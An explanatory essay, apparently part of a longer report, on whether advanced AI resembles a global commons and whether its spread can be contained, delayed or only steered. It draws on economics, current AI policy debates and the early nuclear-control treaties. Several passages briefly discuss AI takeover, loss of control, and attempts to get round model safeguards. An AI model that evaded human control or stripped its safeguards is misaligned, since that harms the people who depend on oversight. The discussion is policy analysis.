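# Advanced AI as a global commons, and whether its spread can be contained or only steered

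## What a global commons is and which parts of advanced AI resemble one

A global commons is a resource or place that no state owns and that any state can harm for everyone. International law recognises four, according to IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity: the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space. *The Global Commons and Common Interests* (2021) adds the deep seabed. Some scholars and UN advisers now describe artificial intelligence similarly, as something whose dangers cross borders and whose benefits ought to reach everyone. Whether they are right affects how far governments can hope to control the spread of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments might be able to stop the spread, only delay it, or only shape it as it happens.

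"AI" is too broad a term here because it covers chips, computer files, know-how and risks. Economists have a simple way to tell these apart.

### Two tests and four kinds of goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people out. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of goods.

| Kind of good | Does use leave less for others? | Can someone keep people out? | Everyday example | International example |
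|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | A cross-border oil reserve |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film-streaming subscription | A satellite network |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | Only at great cost | Fish in a village lake | Ocean fish stocks |
| Public good | No | No | A lighthouse | A stable climate |

The international examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). The lighthouse is the classic case, as *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside, 2009) points out. Both tests are matters of degree. A streaming service, for example, slows down if too many people watch at once. The answers can also change over time. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) attributes to the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom the view that excludability depends on the technology and institutions of the day.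 For example, fencing off an open beach and charging for entry changes what kind of good it is.

### The tragedy of the commons, and how people avoid it

The biologist Garrett Hardin gave common-pool resources their bad reputation. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain that Hardin wrote as nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, because all the herders share it. If there are ten herders and the extra animal does 1.5 units of damage, its owner gains 1, loses 0.15 and comes out 0.85 ahead, while the group ends up 0.5 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

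Hardin's account of pollution is more useful for AI than his account of the pasture. He saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, because polluters put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Each finds that dumping waste costs less than cleaning it. Private property can protect a pasture, but air is hard to fence, so Hardin wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He called the general remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and gave parking meters as one example.

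Elinor Ostrom showed that Hardin had described only one possible arrangement, open access, in which nobody enforces any rules. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review by Ostrom and colleagues, concluded that tragedies of the commons happen but that users often prevent them. Part of its evidence was a satellite image of grassland in Mongolia and neighbouring parts of Russia and China. Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional group rules and seasonal movements, and about a tenth of its pasture had degraded. About three-quarters had degraded in the Russian part, where the state had set up collectives, and more than a third in the Chinese part, which had collectives first and then separate plots for each household.

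Irrigation in Nepal gave a similar result. Researchers compared 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones, using a measure where 100% means all the land is in full use for one season. At the far end of the canals, where water is scarcest, the farmers' systems averaged 237% and the government's 182%. Neither comparison is an experiment, though the Nepalese study adjusted for system size, the slope of the land and other water sources. Hardin also narrowed his original claim, writing in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged" commons inevitably ends in ruin.

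The groups that succeed tend to know where the resource begins and ends, have ways to measure its condition, start with some trust in one another, and can watch for cheating with little effort. Ostrom and colleagues were much less confident about the planet as a whole. There are billions of users, rich and poor countries want different things, and change comes too fast for people to learn by trial and error. A treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, so any of them can hold out for special privileges. People also can't move to another planet after a mistake. All of these problems seem to apply to AI, and the speed of change is probably a bigger problem for AI than for fisheries or forests.

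### Sorting the parts of AI

Developers train a model with compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other states, firms and individuals. How easily a capability spreads depends considerably on the kind of good involved.

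Chips are ordinary private goods. A chip running one company's training job cannot run another's at the same time, and a seller can turn a buyer away. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on earlier work to describe compute as the most governable part of the AI supply chain, because outsiders can detect and count it, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies make the chips.

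A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access, is a club good because one subscriber's use doesn't deplete the weights and the developer can cut off any account. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes foundation models and the compute that trains them as rival in production but non-rival in inference (running a finished model). This is slightly oversimplified, because every answer takes up chip time and users compete for it when demand is high. The developer's ability to exclude others is also limited. Through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a competitor can reproduce some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights.

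Publicly releasing a model's weights turns them from a club good into a public good. Anyone can download them, one person's copy leaves everyone else's intact, and the developer can no longer withdraw them. Monitoring users is also often infeasible, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But a large model that is free to download may still be expensive to run, so whoever controls the chips keeps some control over its use.

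A public good in this sense can be harmful. Model weights pass the two tests whether they help a doctor or help a novice make a pathogen. The United Nations reserves the similar phrase "digital public good" for things that benefit people. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) uses "open" to describe a system's licence and "public good" to describe whom it serves, and reports that no AI system has yet received formal recognition under the digital public good standard.

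Knowledge of how to make AI safe is mostly a public good too, although Blomquist and colleagues note that the compute, money and specialists needed to produce it are rival and excludable. They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which better tools for understanding a model's inner workings may help both the people who oversee it and those who want to build a more powerful one. This gives competing states a reason to keep such tools to themselves.

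Everyone's shared exposure to AI misuse or accidents resembles an atmosphere more closely than any of these things does. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) defines the AI commons as society's capacity to benefit from AI without tipping into disaster, and compares it to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The incentives match those of Hardin's polluter. A developer that skips a safety test keeps all the revenue from an earlier launch but bears only a small share of any worldwide harm, which no country can opt out of.

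The comparison is weaker on depletion. Greenhouse gases accumulate, and scientists can measure how much is in the air. Risk from AI may not accumulate this way. One release could do all the damage after a thousand harmless ones, and nobody can measure how much margin remains. The economics of polluters' incentives therefore applies to AI better than the economics of setting quotas.

### Where the label fails

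Frontier models are not a commons in law or in economics. In law, a global commons lies outside every state's jurisdiction, but a few firms own the frontier models and run them in data centres on some state's territory. In economics, a common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, but the developer of a closed model can keep people out by refusing them an account.

Garrido-Merchán takes the broader view that data, compute, models, knowledge and energy can all count as commons, because each deteriorates in some way if nobody looks after it. Copying a dataset is free, but somebody has to curate it, host it and defend its licence. This is true, but many things that nobody calls a commons would also pass this test. Garrido-Merchán's own definition of a commons-governed institution also requires a community that sets its own rules for the resource, and the users of a frontier model can't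 do that. The argument is more convincing as a proposal for how people should hold these resources, through publicly funded computing centres or jointly built open models, than as a description of who holds them now.

The language of shared goods also has practical drawbacks. Blomquist and colleagues worry that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the leading developers and states will feel less responsible for it, even though they have most of the leverage. Poorer countries may also suspect that safety rules are a way of holding back their development, as many did in climate negotiations.

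### Who has to supply safety

If a low risk of disaster from AI is a global public good, who must provide it depends on what type of good it is. In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished five types of global public good according to whose effort counts. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied these types to AI in 2016.

| Type | What supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement hard? |
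|---|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | The most capable state or coalition | Defence against asteroids | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The state that does least | Eradication of a disease | Usually |
| Combined effort | The total of what all states do | Protection of the climate and the ozone layer | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States refraining from something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on testing them | Yes |
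| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers or for measuring time | No, but enough states must join |

AI safety could go in any of these rows, depending on one's view of the danger. Suppose the hard part is finding a technical method to make a very powerful system reliably do what its makers intend, and the method would be easy to copy once found. Then safety is a best single effort, and one rich country or company might supply it for the whole world. AI Impacts put the technical problem in this row, provided countries are not racing one another. Even then, too little safety work may be done. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, observes that leaders would still prefer another capable country to pay.

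If the method is expensive to use and any one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, safety is a weakest-link good, and the number of developers matters a great deal. If each of five developers has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, and their chances are independent, all five avoid it about 95% of the time. With a hundred equally careful developers, that falls to about 37%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because developers copy one another's precautions and mistakes, but the example shows why people who hold this view of the danger will want to limit diffusion, while those who hold the technical view may not care very much.

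Other beliefs lead to the remaining rows. Blomquist and colleagues treat common standards for safety assessment as a combined effort, because developers can move to places with laxer rules if too few countries take part. If the main danger is a race in which everyone cuts corners, the world needs mutual restraint. AI Impacts also listed under mutual restraint a promise by each country not to seize the benefits of a superhuman system for itself. Its analysis assumed that governments would lead development. Companies now lead it, so any such restraint would have to bind them too. A shared format for reporting accidents would be only coordination, the easiest type to supply and probably the least valuable here.

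Anomaly has a more basic objection, that the framework works only for outcomes nearly everybody recognises as beneficial. On this view, Barrett stretched it too far by applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning, which many people do not want. A ban on open-weight frontier models looks more like the cloning case than the eradication of polio. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, for example, concluded in 2025 that the benefits of such models probably outweighed the risks they added.

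### Containment, delay and steering

Containment means limiting who can obtain a capability, whether for good or for a time. Steering means accepting that the capability will spread and shaping the order in which people build things, the design of what they build, the terms of use and society's readiness. (Engineers also speak of "containment" when they keep a model inside its test environment, which is a different sense of the word.)

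Temporary delay falls between containment and steering. It restricts access, as containment does, but in order to gain time for steering, so its value depends on what people do before it ends. Hausenloy and Dennis recommended something like this when they urged a UN advisory body to call for a halt to the open release of frontier models until the world had an acceptable system for deciding which risks to take.

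The kind of good sets limits on all three. A government can ration chips and a company can close an account, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded. Some writers go further and hold that lasting containment must fail for any technology this useful. History offers a fair number of attempts to check that claim against, from arms treaties to export bans, and five questions make them comparable:

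1. What did the rules cover? A material, a machine, a piece of information and a way of using something are not equally easy to control.
2. Was there a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or supplier through which everyone who wanted the technology had to pass?
3. Could the parties see cheating? Verification is the general name for the means by which they check that others are keeping an agreement.
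4. Who gained by staying out, and could the members do anything to make staying out less attractive?
5. What happened to the spread? It may have stopped, slowed down, taken a different form or carried on as before.

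## The argument that the spread of AI cannot be contained

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, is probably the best-known writer to hold that people cannot contain AI, though he also insists that they must. His 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, *The Coming Wave*, is about AI and synthetic biology. An excerpt from it, *From the Page* (2025), defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies at any stage". This includes controlling uses that inventors fail to foresee, as well as keeping a technology out of the wrong hands. Thomas Edison, for example, meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most people wanted to play music on it.

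The first chapter of Suleyman's book is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and the second-to-last is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) say in their review, *AI's Wave*, that about three-quarters of the text supports the first title. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in their review, *The Coming Wave*, list four features that Suleyman thinks make containment hard: the technologies have general uses, evolve very fast, let small groups do disproportionate harm, and act with growing autonomy.

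Part of the contradiction is a matter of wording. The book ends with ten steps, most of which are forms of steering, such as funding for safety research, audits, companies that pursue more than profit, and more technical skill in government. Only a few would restrict access. Suleyman wants to slow development, perhaps with export controls, and thinks this could work for a while in some fields. Axios reported in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that he also wanted governments to license powerful systems. So he seems to think that permanent containment is impossible and that a mixture of delay and steering is necessary.

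In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman shifts to using "contain" to mean securing and controlling a system that keeps getting smarter. But he adds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do this constantly, and that less safe systems may be quicker to develop, so it still matters who has the technology. Both pairs of reviewers doubt that anyone could carry out his programme. Mitcham and Fuchs point out that it needs a "we" that Suleyman admits does not exist. Khooshabeh and Underwood think he relies too much on the nation-state, since no state could contain these technologies alone.

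Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also taken both sides. In 2025 he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought progress was unstoppable, but believed people could change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and how they introduce the technology to society. In January 2026 he went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling even a substantial slowdown untenable.

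Then in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed giving the US government the power to block or reverse the release of a model. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of compute, outside testers would examine it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. His main evidence for the change was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much frontier models could endanger computer security.

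These positions are compatible up to a point. Amodei compares his proposal to the rules for aircraft, under which a regulator can ground one aeroplane without stopping aviation. But blocking a model is still containment for the people who would have used it. He also wants democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries, and expects governments may need harsher rules if models come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material. "We can steer but not stop" is therefore a poor summary of what he now recommends.

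### The premises

The general argument has five premises, which different people have defended:

1. Demand is strong and general. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman write of "irresistible incentives" in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), because every country, company and individual will want some version of AI. Developers also aim for generality, so a system that can diagnose a disease may be able to create one.
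2. Nobody can make the world unlearn how to build it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many organisations have published their complete code, data and training methods.
3. Copying is nearly free. Bremmer and Suleyman give the example of Llama-1, a model whose weights leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023.
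4. The cost of matching a given capability keeps falling. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this the centre of her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.
5. Rivals gain if one side stops. According to Bremmer and Suleyman, Washington and Beijing both regard AI as a contest with one winner, and would see a pause as unilateral disarmament. Amodei's January 2026 essay adds that authoritarian countries would simply carry on if companies in democracies stopped.

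These premises support two conclusions, either of which can be true without the other. Demand and rivalry are reasons to doubt that anyone can stop the leading developers from building more capable models. Published knowledge, cheap copying and falling costs make it doubtful that those developers can keep what they have built to themselves. A worldwide halt at the frontier would not stop existing capabilities from spreading, and a government that cannot halt progress might still be able to confine the newest models to a few companies for a while.

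Easy copying also matters only after theft, a leak or deliberate publication has released a model's weights, and people can make all three rarer. A closed model's weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but the developer's security restricts access to them.

Rivalry is the most contested premise. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei uses it to rule out doing very much, on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial attitude makes good outcomes less likely. The premise is partly self-fulfilling, because a government that believes its rival won't stop has a reason not to stop either.

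### How long a price barrier lasts

It is fairly easy to put numbers on the falling-cost premise. Suppose a capability costs C when a developer first reaches it, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C divided by r multiplied by itself t times. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once that figure has fallen to B, which happens after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r}$$

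years. Take a capability that first costs $1 billion and a group that can spend $10 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold. If it falls threefold a year, this takes 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years. If it falls tenfold a year, it takes exactly two.

In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amodei guessed that the true rate was about fourfold a year. Bremmer and Suleyman's figures suggest a similar rate for the cost of running a model. They report that three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source developers had matched its performance with models 60 times cheaper to run, or a factor of 3.9 a year.

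| Yearly fall in cost | Wait for a group with $10 million | Wait for a group with $100,000 | Extra wait if a policy doubles all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 7.6 months |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 3.6 months |

The last column shows that a policy that works only by making AI more expensive would achieve little, since doubling the price of everything adds only about half a year to the wait. Slowing the rate at which costs fall would add much more. If r dropped from 3 to 2, the group with $10 million would wait 6.6 years instead of 4.2. Costs fall partly because training methods improve, so keeping new methods secret could in principle delay the spread of AI more than making chips scarce, though so much is already public that it's hard to be confident.

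A more serious limitation is that the formula describes a group that trains its own model, and most groups won't need to. A developer with $500 million could match the billion-dollar model in under eight months at r = 3. If that developer publishes the weights, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run them. How long containment lasts therefore depends much more on the least cautious rich developer than on what a terrorist group can afford, which makes containment a weakest-link good in Scott Barrett's sense. Theft and distillation can shorten that time further.

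This also explains why people who broadly agree give such different figures. Toner is describing how fast the hardware requirement falls when she writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most, which is how long it takes for somebody to offer the public something comparable.

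### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

Toner's main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox or hack a power grid. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time. The best model costs more to train each year, so only a few organisations can build it and a government can hope to keep track of them. But the cost of reaching any set level of ability falls each year, so the number of people a government would have to watch keeps growing.

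Toner thinks AI has developed the way nuclear technology would have if the amount of uranium needed for a weapon had kept shrinking. Inspectors could have started by tracking large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anybody with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The distinction settles part of the disagreement about export controls. She says restrictions on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many countries or companies can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier training run may need.

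Improvements in training methods also weaken Amodei's June 2026 proposal, which would require tests above a set amount of compute. That threshold is aimed at frontier models, but the level of skill with biological weapons that makes a model dangerous stays the same. As training methods improve, a later developer could reach that level with too little compute to trigger a test. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would subject more developers to the tests.

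Toner still sees a role for governments. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment, though they may not use the time well. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or make it start earlier by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

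Some people object that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts that this will sometimes work, but treats it as one use of the buffer, since having a better model does not by itself update a hospital's computers. She also admits that the buffer could be too short. Several dangers might arrive at once, or somebody might discover a technique that makes published models much better at hacking with almost no warning.

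Toner's argument explicitly leaves out AI takeover, in which humans lose control of the systems. Societies have long experience adapting to bad people's use of powerful tools, but none dealing with machines more capable than humans. This is a big exception, because anyone whose main fear is takeover could accept everything Toner says about terrorists and still want strict control of frontier AI.

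However, such control would also work only for a limited time. The level of ability that makes a takeover possible is fixed, so the cost of reaching it would presumably fall, as it would for any other level. Restricting the frontier would give researchers time to learn how to make such systems safe, but it would not protect anyone from a careless developer who reached that level later, unless safe systems were by then good enough at stopping unsafe ones.

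### Brittleness and escalation

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They think such policies are hard to enforce and that any failure would be severe.

They worry that a society that relies on keeping AI scarce has few other defenses if weights leak or an adversary learns to train its own model. Scarcity also creates weak points. If most applications run on one company's model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the access that some safety research requires.

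They would put the main defences downstream of the model, where attacks do their damage. Someone who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and nothing in them shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect against such emails whichever model the attacker used. For biological weapons, they recommend controls on materials and equipment.

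The phishing example suits the argument unusually well, because nearly everyone writes emails. Detailed help with a dangerous virus is easier to recognise and has far fewer legitimate users. So the point about missing context is probably a stronger objection to relying on safeguards inside models against everyday fraud than against the catastrophic misuse that worries advocates of nonproliferation.

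Kapoor and Narayanan also argue in the 2026 essay that restrictions tend to escalate. Chip controls don't keep dangerous capabilities from the public if anyone can download a comparable model or pay to use one. To make the controls work, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then paid access, and might end up approving each release or controlling where researchers can travel. The nuclear regime was enormously expensive, but governments did not have to rebuild it every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restrictions to specify in advance where they would stop.

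This is a reasonable demand, but escalation isn't inevitable. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed was narrower, covering only people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that limiting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They treat US chip controls as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree. In the 2025 essay they accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that some of their own recommendations, such as encouraging open models, might make one harder to control. They consider that danger speculative,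 so their case against nonproliferation depends considerably on a prediction about what AI will become.

### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the fullest defence of restricting access. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They want to keep catastrophic capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors but, as critics often overlook, do not expect to keep them from major powers. They propose three sets of measures.

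Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. A chip can also estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and its built-in software could shut it down in the wrong country or when its permission to operate expires.

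Information security covers a model's weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but think it implausible to stop the most capable intelligence services. Trying to stop those services would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. The three are more concerned about publication, because weights that anyone can download are, in their words, "irreversibly proliferated". They want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

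AI security covers models that the public uses through a company. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a genuine virologist gets fuller access than an anonymous account. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would bear some legal responsibility if their models helped someone cause great harm. According to the paper, some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round their safeguards before one succeeded.

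None of these layers has to be perfect, because each should catch some of what the others miss. But if one rich developer publishes a dangerous model, identity checks at every other company become largely irrelevant. Keeping track of chips doesn't help much either, since, as Bremmer and Suleyman observe, running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The agreement on publication is therefore the most important part of the plan, and it also needs the most cooperation between governments.

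*Superintelligence Strategy* answers the premise about rivalry. A country may lose if it stops developing AI while its rival continues, but neither gains if terrorists obtain AI that can design pathogens. The paper compares this shared interest to the way the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. For competition between the great powers, it relies on deterrence. A state that seemed close to a dangerous lead could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and, in the worst case, by attacking its data centres. If that threat is credible, racing ahead is less attractive than the premise assumes. However, this form of deterrence is extremely dangerous, because a government might misjudge the purpose of a rival's project.

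Their view of nonproliferation is close to Toner's. She reads their proposal as an indefinite regime and argues against it on that basis, but their chapter on the subject ends by calling nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and says it "gives time" for societies to become more resilient. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where effort should go. They put far more into restricting access, while she thinks most of it should go into preparing for the day when restrictions fail.

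### Technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has used history to challenge the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that people have abandoned, delayed or barely pursued despite their apparent value, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). American regulators prevented trials of vaccines against strep A, a common and sometimes deadly bacterium, from the 1970s into the 2000s. Genetically modifying people might give a country an economic advantage, yet countries have held back without a treaty binding them all. A Chinese court sent a Chinese scientist to prison after he edited the genes of babies.

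Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collected further cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and pointed out a bias in how people remember them. Widely used technologies are part of everyday life, while those that people decided not to build leave little trace, so anyone who reasons from familiar examples will overestimate how often technologies spread.

This history refutes the strongest version of the argument, that a useful technology will always spread. It is less clear that it shows much about AI. Human cloning has few eager customers and offends many people, whereas AI already has an enormous market. A regulator can stop a vaccine trial because the trial needs a clinic, volunteers and official approval, but someone running a downloaded model needs none of these. The cases also mix moral revulsion, cautious regulation and lack of interest, only some of which a government could use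 to contain AI.

Grace's objection to the rivalry premise is probably more important than the list. A race makes sense only if the winner benefits. If the system both sides are racing to build would probably destroy the winner too, each side does better by stopping, whatever the other does. Whether governments race then depends largely on how dangerous they believe the technology to be.

### From "not for ever" to "only steered"

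Even if all five premises are true, they show only that dangerous capabilities will eventually reach people whom governments would like to keep them from. The conclusion that AI's spread can only be steered also requires delay to be impossible or not worthwhile, and hardly anyone in this debate believes that. Toner supports limited restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help for a time, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them in order to gain time. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two.

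They still disagree about the drawbacks of delay. Even if a policy holds back each dangerous capability for only a year, new ones keep arriving, so the government's power over developers could become permanent. The value of a delay also depends on the danger. An extra six months could be very useful for repairing software once defenders know where the flaws are, but it may be too short to help much with developing a new vaccine or improving ventilation in public buildings.

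Steering also has a problem, which its supporters discuss less often. Changing what developers build, and in what order, usually requires power over them. A government that can make a company test a model before release can also delay the release. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the light regulation of self-driving cars, where the more cautious company, Waymo, did better than its rivals Cruise and Uber. But by their own account, regulators could always threaten to revoke a licence, and Cruise fell behind largely because it lost one.

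Amodei's 2025 essay also makes steering depend on containment. He wanted researchers to learn how to read the inner workings of AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful, which meant steering the order in which people build things. To make time for this, he wanted export controls that would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on safety. Without such a lead, he thought, competition with China would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

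As the cost of developing a capability falls, governments lose the power to contain it and the power to steer it at about the same rate. Few developers can afford a capability that requires a billion dollars and a supply of scarce chips, so a government can restrict or direct them. Once the cost falls to $10 million, there may be hundreds of developers in many countries, and rules about design will be nearly as hard to enforce as rules about access. Anyone who downloads a model and removes a safeguard has evaded both kinds of rules.

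Some kinds of steering need much less power. Governments and charities can pay for safety research, and customers can prefer safer products. Preparing society for the harm requires hardly any control over developers, because a city can filter the air in its buildings and a hospital can replace its old software no matter who builds the next model. But it does require money and competent administration from many institutions, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not well known for being good at it.

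## The nuclear and biological weapons treaties

Governments have been trying to contain nuclear weapons for eighty years and biological weapons for more than fifty. Nearly every state has joined both of the main treaties, but nuclear weapons are easier to control. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only specialised plants can make, and international inspectors track both materials. Microbes for a biological weapon can be grown from a single vial in the same equipment that makes vaccines, and no international inspectorate checks for such weapons. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much inspections and a hard-to-make ingredient add to a treaty commitment.

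### Putting the dangerous work under one owner

Early in 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. One of them, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the two committees behind it. They unanimously rejected the obvious solution, a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors.

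Making power station fuel and making bomb explosive involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intent. A single plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need) might require 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. An agency that only carried out inspections would also soon know less about the technology than the people it was inspecting.

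The consultants' alternative relied on controlling uranium, the only substance found in nature in any quantity that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, the problem would be vastly more difficult. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep the safer activities, such as medical research with radioactive materials and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without difficult processing.

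This would make inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants also wanted violations to show up early. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one of the safer power reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it, which would give other countries time to respond.

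Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made punishment central, though the consultants had said little about it. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he wanted swift penalties for violations and no veto to protect violators, although the UN Charter gave five powers a veto over such measures. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the new system was working.

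The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, and to work out the details of control later. The Soviet government also insisted on keeping its veto, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Gromyko made an early version of the argument that nobody can contain a powerful technology, and he had good reason to believe it because his own government was building a bomb. According to a June 1946 newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he told the UN commission that the secret would inevitably become the property of many countries.

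That December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, gives two reasons for the refusal. The Soviet foreign minister called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, which was a fair description of the plan's early stages. Stalin had also begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A more generous American offer would therefore probably have failed too.

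The plan relied on controlling uranium mines, but by the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more abundant than people had thought. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, concludes that control of the mines was no longer workable. Later rules concentrated on the plants that turn uranium into bomb material, which are harder to build and hide than mines.

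### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. His offer led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* turned the offer into a general bargain in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with help from other members. States that already have nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

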